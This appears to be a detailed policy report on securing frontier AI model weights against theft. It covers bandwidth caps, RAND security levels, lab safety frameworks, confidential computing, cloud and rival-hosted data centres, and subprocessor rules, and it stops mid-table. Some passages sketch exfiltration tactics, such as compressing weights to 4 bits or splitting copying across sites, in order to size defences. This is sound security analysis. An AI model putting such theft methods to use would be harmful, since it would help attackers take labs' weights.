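- at 10 gigabits per second, 8 trillion ÷ 10 billion = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes
- at 1 megabit per second, 8 trillion ÷ 1 million = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
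| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

A thief could finish copying the weights before anyone had read the alert at the fastest speed, but would have to stay hidden for three months while using the whole connection at the slowest. SL4 requires hardware to enforce the speed limit, because an attacker who controlled the servers could switch off a limit in software. The SL5 Task Force also wants a physical limit at the boundary around the weights that still works if every other defence fails.

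An attacker could cut the 93 days to 23 by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the file a quarter of the size but somewhat lowers the model's quality. If ten sites hold the same model and each has its own limit of 1 megabit per second, an attacker inside all ten could take a different tenth from each and finish in just over nine days. Even the full 93 days may not be long enough to catch the best attackers, because according to RAND, most advanced hacking operations go on for years before anyone discovers them.

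The limit also does nothing about a disk in someone's pocket, so it works only together with searches and a ban on devices.

### Why inference is harder to protect than training

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and almost free, while others thought they could be useful only if they seriously harmed legitimate work. Both views could be right, but for different kinds of site.

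A training cluster has no public users. Its chips exchange huge amounts of data with each other but need to send little outside until the run ends, so a tight limit on outgoing data barely affects the lab's work.

An inference site has to send answers to its users, so a cap on its outbound bandwidth must leave room for them. A token of English text is about four characters, or 32 bits, so a cap of 1 megabit per second allows about 31,000 tokens a second. A site with 100,000 GPUs that each produce 100 tokens a second would need 320 megabits per second for its answers alone. An attacker who took over that whole connection could send out a terabyte of weights in about seven hours, but users would notice the interruption. Hiding the weights in just 1% of the traffic would take only 29 days.

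Inference also requires more copies of the weights, one for every site that serves customers. Each site adds its own guards, technicians and suppliers, and a thief needs to exploit only the weakest of them. The service has to stay online, so the lab can't cut the connection whenever it notices something unusual. Customers can also copy some of a model's abilities without the weights, by training another model on its answers. Physical security can't prevent this technique, which is called distillation.

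A research cluster used for training may be harder to secure than a small inference site with a few trusted users. Researchers change the training code every day and want broad access, while a finished model can run for months on unchanged software.

A limit on outgoing data works worst for training across several sites. With Google's Decoupled DiLoCo method, for example, data the size of the whole model passes between sites every 24 steps, so a monitor that watches for terabytes leaving the building would be triggered all day. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* warns that if nobody can secure such connections, labs might have to carry the data between sites on physical media, which could rule out this kind of training. A lab may therefore have to choose between a very secure site and the flexibility to combine several smaller ones.

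### What the labs promise

Anthropic has published the most detail. Its current protections, called ASL-3, aim to keep weights "highly protected against most attackers", according to the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap (updated 19 October 2026).

The ASL-3 security standard, as defined in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), did not cover the strongest attackers. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company. It also excluded insiders with sophisticated skills or government backing, whereas an earlier version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied ASL-3 to a model.

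Anthropic argued that its main concern at this level was large numbers of people using a model to help make weapons, and that they were more likely to do so by getting around the model's safeguards than by stealing it. It also thought that the few employees capable of stealing the weights added little to the risk. This argument is reasonable for amateurs with training in chemistry, but it offers little reassurance about a state that wants to steal the model for its own use.

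Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| When models can | Anthropic's own security plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | At least ASL-3, applied to more uses | Roughly SL4 |
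| Automate the work of top research teams | Research into extreme security, and close monitoring of all internal AI development | Roughly SL4, plus protection from the most privileged insiders |

Anthropic says it can't promise to follow the right-hand column unilaterally, because a lab that paused to improve its security might fall behind less careful rivals. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development if it reached a new capability level without the required safeguards. The 2026 policy still commits it to delay, but only in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its competitors have strong protections.

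OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires security controls for models with "High" capability in areas such as biology. If a model reached "Critical" capability, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified strong enough controls. The framework doesn't use RAND's scale, so outsiders can't easily tell which attackers the controls are meant to stop.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 refers to RAND's security levels, recommending about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. RAND's definition of SL2 doesn't require protection against insiders or determined criminal groups. Google DeepMind's stated target for dangerous biological knowledge is therefore lower than Anthropic's, though Google's actual security may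 well exceed that target.

None of the three frameworks includes a commitment to reach SL5. Labs also publish little evidence about how well their controls work, since a detailed account would help attackers.

Anthropic's newest security goals, added in October, reflect its move into leasing its own sites. They cover the physical security of data centres and the security of machines that it runs without a cloud company's software. Anthropic wants to complete most of the planned improvements by July 2027. Its first directly leased site opened in 2026, so some sites will hold machines before all the improvements are in place.

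### What law and official codes require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. The law doesn't set a security level. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that New York also requires published frameworks.

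Under SB 53, a developer has to report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed national rules under which the theft alone would count as one. That would be a clear improvement, because the harm from stolen weights might come years later and be hard to trace.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 and signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, is voluntary but more specific. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop. These must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, as well as insiders. The code also describes measures for unreleased weights, including a register of every device and location that holds them, strong encryption and limits on physical access. A lab can use other measures if they achieve the same result.

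The United States doesn't yet have a binding standard for AI data centres. In July 2026, NIST published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), and took comments until 25 September. The draft compares the threats to AI data centres with existing guidance for supercomputers and looks for gaps. A law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), links the draft to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

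A standard would still need someone to enforce it. RAND has described several options, including government enforcement for high-risk developers, a government programme to approve developers for federal work, and an industry group that certifies its members. Approval for federal work may be the easiest to introduce, because the government can set conditions on what it buys. Until a standard is enforced, contracts between labs and their suppliers probably affect a site's security more than any law does.

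### What the higher levels cost

There seems to be no public estimate of the cost of building a gigawatt site to SL4 or SL5. The building probably isn't the main expense. It accounts for about $10.6 billion of the roughly $45 billion cost of a gigawatt site, so if secure construction made the building 20% more expensive (an assumed figure), the total would rise by about 5%.

Delays and lost performance could easily cost more. A gigawatt of full compute costs about $16 billion a year, so a three-month delay costs the lab $4 billion of computing. If security checks slow the chips by 1%, the lab loses another $160 million of computing a year.

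Responding to an attack is also expensive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI cluster, and that operators lose compute time when they isolate machines. Shutting down 100,000 GPUs for a day would cost $12 million at $5 per GPU-hour. After several false alarms, an operator might hesitate to shut them down again.

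Of the burdens that security imposes, lost research time is the hardest to measure. At SL5, security takes priority even when the service is failing, so an engineer couldn't plug in an outside device to diagnose a critical fault. Anthropic has built small prototypes of highly secure working environments to find out how much they would slow its staff down. It finished the first phase in September 2026 but gave no figure for lost productivity, and it put less work into the physical security that such environments would need.

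Anthropic's *Previous goals* also shows how this work competes with more urgent improvements. In May, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to concentrate on broader security upgrades. That was probably sensible, since RAND advises labs to put one level's measures properly in place before spending heavily on the next. But RAND makes an exception for work with long lead times, which a lab has to start early if it wants to move quickly.

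### Is SL5 achievable?

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". Labs have to serve their models to millions of people over the internet, and RAND didn't believe that standard products could defend any connected system against a determined and capable state. Sceptics conclude that labs trying to reach SL5 would waste money and fall behind without succeeding.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 site that a developer could build now with proven technology. The site would divide its system into strictly separated parts and connect them with data diodes, which physically allow data to travel in only one direction, so a stolen password couldn't reverse the flow. Designers would keep critical components simple enough to prove mathematically that they behave as intended.

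The site would achieve this by doing much less than an ordinary data centre, with fixed software, limited connections and few people inside. RAND recommends such a site for national security, emergency response and trials. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) compare it to a single-purpose factory and argue that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

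Security Level 5 (SL5) looks possible for a small inference site but not yet for a public chatbot or a frontier training run. The SL5 Task Force isn't sure that chips with the necessary security features will be available in time. RAND expected that labs would need help from national security agencies. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's 2024 report, calls for a national effort to provide that help.

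Labs can make model weights much more secure without reaching SL5. Very few states can mount the operations that SL5 is meant to stop, and they do so against only a handful of targets. A data centre at SL4 would protect against most of what those states do and everything weaker attackers can manage.

The objection that SL5 will come too late is harder to answer. Anthropic thinks AI systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry at that point. The SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some inference in isolated environments soon. Labs have already signed leases for many of the buildings that will hold the models of 2027 and 2028. If those leases and designs don't allow for the stronger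 walls, separate networks and hardware checks that the higher levels require, the labs will have to rebuild occupied sites or keep their most capable models somewhere else.

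## Which outside providers can hold the weights

A lab that rents its machines has to protect its weights from the provider as well as from outside thieves, because the provider controls the building, the power and often the software that the lab's own software runs on. As Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), a lab's weights can be no more secure than the companies that host them.

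### Four risks of rented machines

Other tenants are the easiest risk to deal with, because a lab can avoid most of it by renting whole machines or a whole building. When a machine passes from one customer to the next, both still depend on the provider to wipe it properly.

The provider's staff maintain the servers even if the lab rents the whole building. Technicians replace broken parts, and administrators update the software that starts and monitors the servers. One of these employees could take a bribe, or a thief could steal an administrator's login.

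The provider could also take the weights as a company. Its executives might want a competitor's model, and they can change the rules that restrain their staff. A government could also force the provider to hand the weights over. American courts can order an American cloud company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. During a standoff between Anthropic and the Trump administration in June, Fortune (2026) quoted the cloud analyst David Linthicum as saying that anyone betting on AI companies should have seen government intervention coming.

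An outside provider has its own suppliers, such as server makers, firmware developers and cleaning contractors, and the lab may never learn who they are. A compromised part can reach several providers at once, so splitting the work among providers doesn't remove this risk.

The table applies the four risks to the main ways of renting.

| Arrangement | Other tenants | Provider's staff | Provider or government | Suppliers |
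|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot machines in a shared pool | High | High, because the lab can't vet a changing set of sites | Depends on the provider | Unknown to the lab |
| Hyperscaler's dedicated cluster | Low | Moderate, with strong internal controls | The provider often has its own AI models | Large, but the provider designs many parts itself |
| Neocloud | Low if the lab rents whole machines | Varies widely | Usually no rival model, but less money for security | Often includes a separate building owner |
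| Site the lab leases for itself | Very low | Lower, if the lab runs the servers | The building's owner still controls access and power | The lab can choose more of them |
| Rival lab's data centre | Low in a separate building | High | Strongest motive to copy the weights | Chosen by the rival |

These ratings are rough judgements, and a careful neocloud could be safer than a careless hyperscaler.

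Spot machines are poorly suited to holding weights because of turnover. Suppose a lab runs a model on 1,000 spot machines, and the provider withdraws and replaces 1% of them every hour. The lab would load its weights onto a replacement machine about 87,600 times a year, compared with roughly 1,000 initial loads on a reserved cluster. Many of those loads would go to machines the lab had used before, but it would still have to trust the provider to wipe each machine every time it was withdrawn.

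Neoclouds often rent out machines without adding their own software layer, which gives the lab more control. But many lease their buildings from others, so the guards and technicians may work for another company. Neoclouds also borrow heavily against their servers, and if one fails, its lenders may take machines that recently held a model. An accelerator's memory soon clears without power, but disks keep their contents, so the lab needs to encrypt them and hold the keys somewhere else.

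When a lab leases a site for itself, another company still owns it. Forlini reports that Anthropic's partners in its Anthropic Direct programme will manage the data centres on an ongoing basis. Anthropic has more control over the servers than it would in an ordinary cloud, but other companies' employees will still work in the building.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing, which shields data from a machine's operator, is the main technical defence against a landlord. On a server with Nvidia GPUs, it works roughly like this:

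1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip at the factory and publishes a certificate that lets others check the chip's signature.
2. When the server starts, the processor and GPUs record a digital fingerprint of the software they load.
3. The lab's key server, which runs somewhere the lab trusts more, sends the machine a random number. The machine returns a signed report that contains this number and the fingerprints. This is called remote attestation, and the random number stops anyone from reusing an old report.
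4. The lab checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software.
5. If everything matches, the key server sends the key that decrypts the weights. It travels over an encrypted link that ends inside a protected part of the processor's memory.
6. The processor decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU, and the GPU decrypts them into memory that the provider's software can't read.

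Users' requests and the model's answers can follow the same protected route. The provider can still switch off the machine, but its administrators can't copy the weights just by logging in.

The H100 doesn't encrypt the memory next to the chip. Nvidia instead relies on hardware barriers that block outside software, and on the difficulty of tampering with memory sealed in the same package as the chip.

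Confidential computing slows inference only slightly. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests, and almost none for large models and long texts. Nearly all the delay came from moving data between the processor and the GPU. For a gigawatt of compute at $16 billion a year, a 7% loss would cost about $1.1 billion a year, but large models should lose much less.

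Training can be far slower. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that each training step on four protected GPUs took eight times as long on average as without protection, and nearly 42 times as long in the worst case. The GPUs had to encrypt and check the results they exchanged, and training involves a huge number of exchanges. No lab would accept that slowdown for a frontier run. Newer chips encrypt these links in hardware, which should help a great deal, though the claim of almost no slowdown on Blackwell comes from Nvidia, which makes the chips.

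Support also depends on the chip:

| Accelerator | Protection announced by early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | Confidential mode with a suitable processor, but no encryption on the direct links between GPUs |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | Adds encryption on the links between GPUs |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin racks | Covers processors, GPUs and links across a whole rack, the first Nvidia racks to do so |
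| Google TPU | Google uses isolated TPU machines for its own Private AI Compute service |
| Amazon Trainium | Relies on AWS's Nitro System, which is designed to keep AWS staff out of customers' machines |

This matters for Anthropic because it runs much of Claude on TPUs and Trainium. Neither Anthropic nor Broadcom has said whether the TPU racks in Anthropic's leased sites will have protection similar to Google's own service.

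Researchers with physical access to the machine have repeatedly broken leading versions of confidential computing, including in several academic demonstrations in 2025. Manufacturers generally don't promise protection against hardware tampering. A lab therefore has to trust whoever controls entry to the data hall, usually the site's operator.

Remote attestation can prove what software a genuine chip is running, but not which building the chip is in or who is standing next to it. To check those, the lab needs its own guards or cameras, or at least entry records that the operator can't alter.

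The technology is still worth using because a dishonest administrator would probably have to go to the machine to copy the weights, and guards and searches have a chance of stopping that person. Without it, the administrator might be able to copy them from an office in another country.

### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud providers

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, accused Anthropic in November 2025 of probably breaking version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was then in force. Under the policy's ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic promised strong protection from several groups of attackers, including "corporate espionage teams".

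Habryka's argument had four steps:

1. The policy makes no exception for corporate espionage teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Claude is available in many of these companies' cloud regions, so its weights are probably in many of their ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at one of them could give such a team physical access to the machines and have the entry records altered.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

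The number of sites is the weakest part of the second step. A cloud company can accept a request in one region and process it in another, so a long list of regions doesn't prove that every region holds a copy of the weights. But one badly protected site is enough for the argument, and Anthropic didn't dispute that the three companies host its models.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments and had made no exceptions for cloud providers. He wouldn't discuss particular partners. When Habryka asked whether the protections would hold if a provider's executives approved the theft, Clinton answered by email that a 14 May 2025 change to the policy addressed the concern.

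That change excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the standard. A footnote defined them as insiders who have continuing access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. The dispute was largely about whether an Amazon or Google employee can be an insider at Anthropic.

Habryka thought this stretched the word "insider" too far. The policy's list of attackers mentions "internal employees", and everyone Habryka had asked outside Anthropic took insiders to mean the company's own people. If the footnote also covered anyone at a provider who could reach the machines, Habryka estimated that it would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy would have expected 50 to 100.

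Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, at first said that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy's scope. He pointed to official US guidance that seemed to define insiders by access rather than employer, and he expected most of the people covered to work at Anthropic.

Later in the discussion, Karnofsky narrowed the exclusion considerably. Karnofsky said that the term was meant for people with authorised access to the weights, and that it was unclear why the footnote referred to systems instead. Anthropic was therefore still supposed to protect the weights from a provider's employees who could reach a machine but had no authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky's impression was that it did, though Karnofsky didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners. Habryka thought it unlikely that the weights were protected from these employees.

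Another commenter defended the providers by describing AWS's Nitro System, which has no administrator account that could read a customer's data. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design and found "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise these security claims". Habryka answered that attackers have a long history of defeating hardware once they have unrestricted physical access to it, and noted that Anthropic itself had published a paper on what data centres would need to resist such attacks, which suggested that they didn't yet meet the requirements.

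Both may be right. Nitro is good evidence that an AWS administrator can't copy the weights through software. It is much weaker evidence that the weights are safe from a team with physical access to a rack, plenty of time and an executive's permission.

Habryka considered a theft of this kind unlikely too, putting the chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would think it worth attempting within a year at about 6%. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that the damage to Microsoft if it got caught would far exceed any gain. Habryka replied with a hypothetical case in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, stealing Claude's weights raised its chance of that by 10 percentage points, and it had a 10% chance of getting caught. The numbers work out like this:

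- expected gain: 30% × 10% = 3% of the company's value
- loss at which the theft stops paying: 3% ÷ 10% = 30% of the company's value

On those assumptions, the theft makes financial sense for Microsoft only if discovery would cost the company less than 30% of its value. This calculation leaves out the prison sentences that executives would have to risk for a gain that would go mostly to shareholders.

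Amazon has an even stronger reason not to steal Anthropic's weights, because it has a large investment in Anthropic's success. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Amazon valued its Anthropic notes and shares at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend on AWS.

Habryka's criticism of the wording is stronger than Anthropic's defence of it. A reader in 2025 had no way to know that the policy's insiders might work for another company, and Anthropic's own representatives explained the exclusion in different ways. Anthropic has the better case on how likely the theft was, at least for the three cloud companies that hosted Claude then. But narrowing the definition also matters for ordinary crime because, as one participant in the thread pointed out, hackers often break in by taking over an insider's account, so a company that is weak against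 insiders may also be weak against organised criminals.

Anthropic never publicly settled the question. Karnofsky promised to push for clearer wording, and Anthropic replaced the whole policy in February 2026. Its summaries of the changes up to version 3.3, in May, don't mention cloud providers' staff. The newer policy makes fewer detailed promises about particular attackers, so Habryka's accusation that Anthropic broke a commitment would be harder to make under it. The risk is the same, and Anthropic has since added a compute provider with a much more direct interest in rival models.

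### Claude in a rival's data centre

Anthropic's rental of SpaceX's Colossus clusters is the clearest case of a lab putting its weights in a competitor's data center, since SpaceX develops its own Grok models. Anthropic said the capacity would serve Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers (Euronews, 2026), so at least some of its public models must run on SpaceX's machines.

Anthropic and SpaceX have been vague about who controls the hardware. Euronews wrote that Anthropic would "take full control" of Colossus 1. SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison quotes, describes "Cloud Services Agreements" that give Anthropic access to compute capacity. A cloud provider normally keeps running the hardware under such an agreement. Anthropic may control everything that runs on the chips while SpaceX controls the building and its staff, which would make both descriptions partly true.

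Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 but only part of Colossus 2, which SpaceX's own lab was due to keep using, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Clubic's *SpaceX : l’IA « Colossus » au cœur d’un data center géant* (2026) reports that another AI developer, Reflection AI, agreed to rent Nvidia GB300 chips in Colossus from July. Those chips are probably in Colossus 2, since Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, so Anthropic may share a building with SpaceX's researchers and at least one other lab.

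Neither company has published:

- who can log in to the servers' management systems, and who replaces broken hardware
- whether the GPUs run in confidential mode, and who holds the keys
- whether Anthropic has its own guards, cameras or right to inspect the site
- which Claude models run there, and whether any unreleased ones do
- how Anthropic will confirm that SpaceX has no copies after the lease ends

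flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Gives Your Data to Elon Musk*, a fiercely hostile blog post, points out that the companies' announcements didn't mention data isolation, keys held by the customer or protection from the operator. That omission is weak evidence, because companies rarely describe their defences when they announce a deal. The blog goes too far in asserting that nothing will hide Claude's work from SpaceX, since the H100s and H200s at Colossus 1 do support confidential computing. It is right that a host with physical access has an advantage that this technology can't fully remove.

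The best argument for trusting SpaceX is that if customers caught it stealing weights, it could lose most of its income over a model that would soon be out of date. Its largest customer, reportedly Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter, according to Cape Fear Advisors. By November, rent from Anthropic and Google made up more than half of its revenue, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Musk has also warned that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI.

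This reasoning applies to the company as a whole, but not to an employee who expects a large payment from someone else, or an executive who cares more about winning the AI race than about next year's revenue. Musk had called Anthropic "evil" a few months before the deal. In July he promised not to sabotage it (Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026)), but a lab can't verify a promise the way it can check a signed report from a chip.

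SpaceX can also hurt Anthropic by cutting off its access to the machines, which encryption doesn't prevent. Andrew Moore, who used to run Google Cloud's AI division, told Fortune (2026) that "he who controls the data center" controls how people can use AI. According to flyingpenguin, Musk claimed that SpaceX could withdraw the machines if Claude "engages in actions that harm humanity". The summaries of the contract in both companies' prospectuses mention only the 90-day notice, so it isn't clear whether Musk was describing a real clause.

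Anthropic could limit the damage from a theft at Colossus by keeping its unreleased models elsewhere. It uses its own software to assign work across different chips and clouds, and similar software could enforce this restriction. A thief would then get only a model that was already on sale, though that would still be a serious loss. Anthropic hasn't said whether it does this.

### Weights held abroad

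A site in another country adds a second government to the list of possible attackers. The host state licenses the building, supplies its power and commands the local police. A contract with an American operator can't keep out officials who are willing to break it.

Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project in Abu Dhabi, is the most prominent example. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank and the Emirati company G42 announced it in May 2025 and expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026. G42 builds the site, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Using American operators reduces the risk from the provider's staff, but the site is still under Abu Dhabi's government, and G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser.

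US export policy has focused more on chips than on weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations whose developers hadn't published the weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

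The government then set conditions through individual deals. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, provided they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department didn't publish the requirements, so outsiders can't tell whether they protect weights indirectly, for example by restricting who may enter a site or use its machines.

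An executive order from July 2025 encourages American companies to export complete packages of chips, models and applications. Each package must include measures to secure the models. The order doesn't set a security level, so a package that meets RAND's SL2 might qualify as easily as one that meets SL4.

Weights may have reached the Emirates before Stargate opened. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it was using its GPUs there to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. Running the models on those GPUs at a reasonable speed would be hard without local copies of the weights, although Microsoft didn't say where the weights were.

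A lab could train its best models at home and run only older or smaller ones abroad. This split would also be practical, since a nearby data centre helps users more than researchers. But foreign customers most want to buy the flagship model, and once its weights are in Abu Dhabi, a thief could try to steal them there, however well the lab defends its data centre in Texas.

### Does security limit the choice of provider?

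If weight security seriously limits supply, labs should be turning down usable chips because of where the chips are located, but there is little evidence that they do.

Statements from OpenAI and Anthropic show that security is part of how labs assess hosts, but neither company published a list of pass/fail tests for providers. In 2024, OpenAI called for better isolation between tenants, stronger physical security, and accelerators that can prove their identity, so that weights stay encrypted until they reach an authorised chip. It was describing technology that it hoped the industry would build. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required Anthropic, rather than the provider, to document how its models would meet the standard even in "a third-party partner's environment that may have a different set of safeguards".

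Labs also lease whole buildings. This suits a security-conscious tenant, but labs would do it even without any fear of theft, because a large training run needs thousands of machines close together. Forlini reports that Anthropic's stated reasons for leasing its own sites are to depend less on its competitors and to gain "long-term economic advantages". Better security may be a side benefit of a decision Anthropic would have made anyway.

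Refusals to use a supplier because the weights would be unsafe there would be much stronger evidence, but no frontier lab seems to have announced one. Labs would have little reason to, since an announcement would embarrass a company they might need later, so refusals could be common but private.

The suppliers that Anthropic did accept in 2026 suggest the opposite. Besides the three big clouds, they include a rival lab, the young London-based cloud company Nscale, the former web-delivery specialist Akamai, and several neoclouds. Anthropic's minimum commitments to the three big clouds made up less than a third of its total commitments in early November. Much of the rest is for sites that Anthropic will lease itself, where it can set more of the rules, but Nscale, Lambda and Akamai are selling it something closer to an ordinary cloud service.

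Anthropic's use of Colossus is especially hard to explain if labs put security first. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth but, by Amodei's account, saw demand grow at a rate of 80 times a year in early 2026. On 6 May it announced that it would have all of Colossus 1 within the month. The companies may have spent a long time on security before the announcement, but Anthropic was short of compute and accepted the provider with the clearest motive to copy its models. It later more than doubled its monthly payments. Musk now says Anthropic could seek another 10 GW, according to International Business Times UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). Musk is selling the capacity, so his claim is weak evidence of Anthropic's plans, but it hardly suggests that Anthropic is about to leave over security.

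A more moderate claim fits the facts better. Security may limit what a lab runs at each site without ruling out many sites. A shared spot pool is unsuitable for frontier weights. A lab might accept a rival's building for a model already on public sale, but keep unreleased models and research code in the few places it trusts most. It could then sign with many providers and still be very careful about a small number of them.

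Several kinds of evidence could settle the matter:

| Evidence | What would show that security limits supply | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Security terms in contracts | Specific tests that many providers would fail | General promises of "reasonable" security |
| Records of rejected offers | Labs refused cheap, available chips on security grounds | Price, delivery date and power explain nearly all refusals |
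| Prices | Labs pay more for the same chips at a better-protected site | Protection makes no difference to the rent |
| Location of each model | The newest models run at only a few sites | They run wherever chips are free |
| Response to new rules | Labs drop providers when stricter standards take effect | Labs keep them and change the standards |

The contracts would be the most useful to study, but SpaceX hasn't published its own. Prices might be easier. If two neoclouds offered the same chips for the same term and only one met SL3, the difference in rent would show how much labs value the protection.

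So far, the shortage of chips seems to have influenced the choice of providers more than concern that the providers themselves could access the weights. This may change as models become more capable. Few of the providers Anthropic signed in 2026 are likely to reach roughly SL4, the level Anthropic recommends for models that can automate the work of top research teams, without rebuilding. The first test may come early in 2027, when Anthropic can give notice on its SpaceX leases and will have to decide whether such models can run in a competitor's data centre.

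## How customer data limits where a model can run

Customers own the prompts and files they send and the answers they get back. Contracts, privacy laws and government standards restrict where that data can go. The lab can't waive those restrictions, though it can decide how much risk to take with its own weights.

Suppose a German bank wants to use a lab's newest model on its loan files, and the bank's contract requires processing to stay inside the European Union. The lab has an isolated site in Texas, where guards search everyone and hardware caps the outgoing data, and it also rents ordinary cloud machines in Frankfurt. The weights would be safer in Texas, but the contract rules that site out. Frankfurt meets the bank's needs because the operator has passed the usual audits and lets financial regulators inspect. To serve the bank, the lab has to put a copy of its best weights in Frankfurt,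 even though it may not want them in a building full of other tenants and technicians.

### Subprocessors

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a lab that handles personal data for a business customer is usually a processor, and any company it hires to help handle that data is a subprocessor. The customer must authorise subprocessors. Labs normally get general permission in advance, publish a list of subprocessors and notify customers of additions.

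Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) gives business customers "reasonable notice" before a new subprocessor gets access to their personal data. Customers then have 15 days to object on privacy or security grounds, and silence counts as consent. If a customer objects, the two sides try in good faith to find a solution. Anthropic must bind each subprocessor to similar data protection duties and is liable for their failures much as it is for its own. It must also report a breach to customers within 48 hours of learning of it, so it needs hosts that report breaches quickly.

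These standard terms would delay the use of a new data centre by a few weeks at most. Large customers can negotiate stricter ones.

The lists also show which compute suppliers handle business customers' data. The table compares OpenAI's (2026) list, updated on 9 July, with a 21 July copy of Anthropic's list saved by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives companies' terms.

| Compute supplier | OpenAI's list | Anthropic's list |
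|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 23 countries | Worldwide |
| Google | 6 countries | Worldwide |
| Amazon | US only | Worldwide |
| Oracle | 6 countries | Not listed |
| CoreWeave | 5 countries | Not listed |
| Cerebras, a chip maker with its own cloud | US and Canada | Not listed |
| Palantir | Not listed | US, for Claude for Government only |
| SpaceX | Not listed | Not listed |

A machine-written summary of the October version, in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic sub processors*, names the same three big clouds for all Anthropic products.

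A supplier can join an AI lab's list of cloud partners well after signing a contract. Reuters' *OpenAI lists Google as cloud partner amid growing demand for computing capacity* (2025) reports that Google Cloud was on OpenAI's list by mid-July 2025, about two months after the companies finalised their deal.

SpaceX's absence from the list is odd, because Claude has run on its machines since May. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* said the capacity would directly help subscribers to Claude Pro and Max, which are plans for individuals. The addendum covers only business customers, so it doesn't require Anthropic to notify those subscribers. That may explain the omission, though the list includes two identity-checking companies that serve only the consumer plans.

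Anthropic hasn't explicitly said that business traffic doesn't run on SpaceX's machines. The best evidence that it doesn't is Anthropic's help page *Where are your servers located?*, which refers business customers to the subprocessor list for the cloud providers that process their data. SpaceX isn't on that list, so the list would be incomplete if SpaceX also processed their data.

One subprocessor can also bring in others. Microsoft added OpenAI as a subprocessor for some of its Copilot services in June 2026, according to *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile* (Berry, 2026). Copilot requests can now run on infrastructure that OpenAI operates, and OpenAI has its own suppliers. A company that approved Microsoft's data centres may also need to check those used by OpenAI and its suppliers.

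### Audits, hospitals and banks

The other rules ask more of the data centre operator. The times below are typical, and a well-prepared operator can be faster.

| Rule | What the operator has to do | Time to qualify |
|---|---|---|
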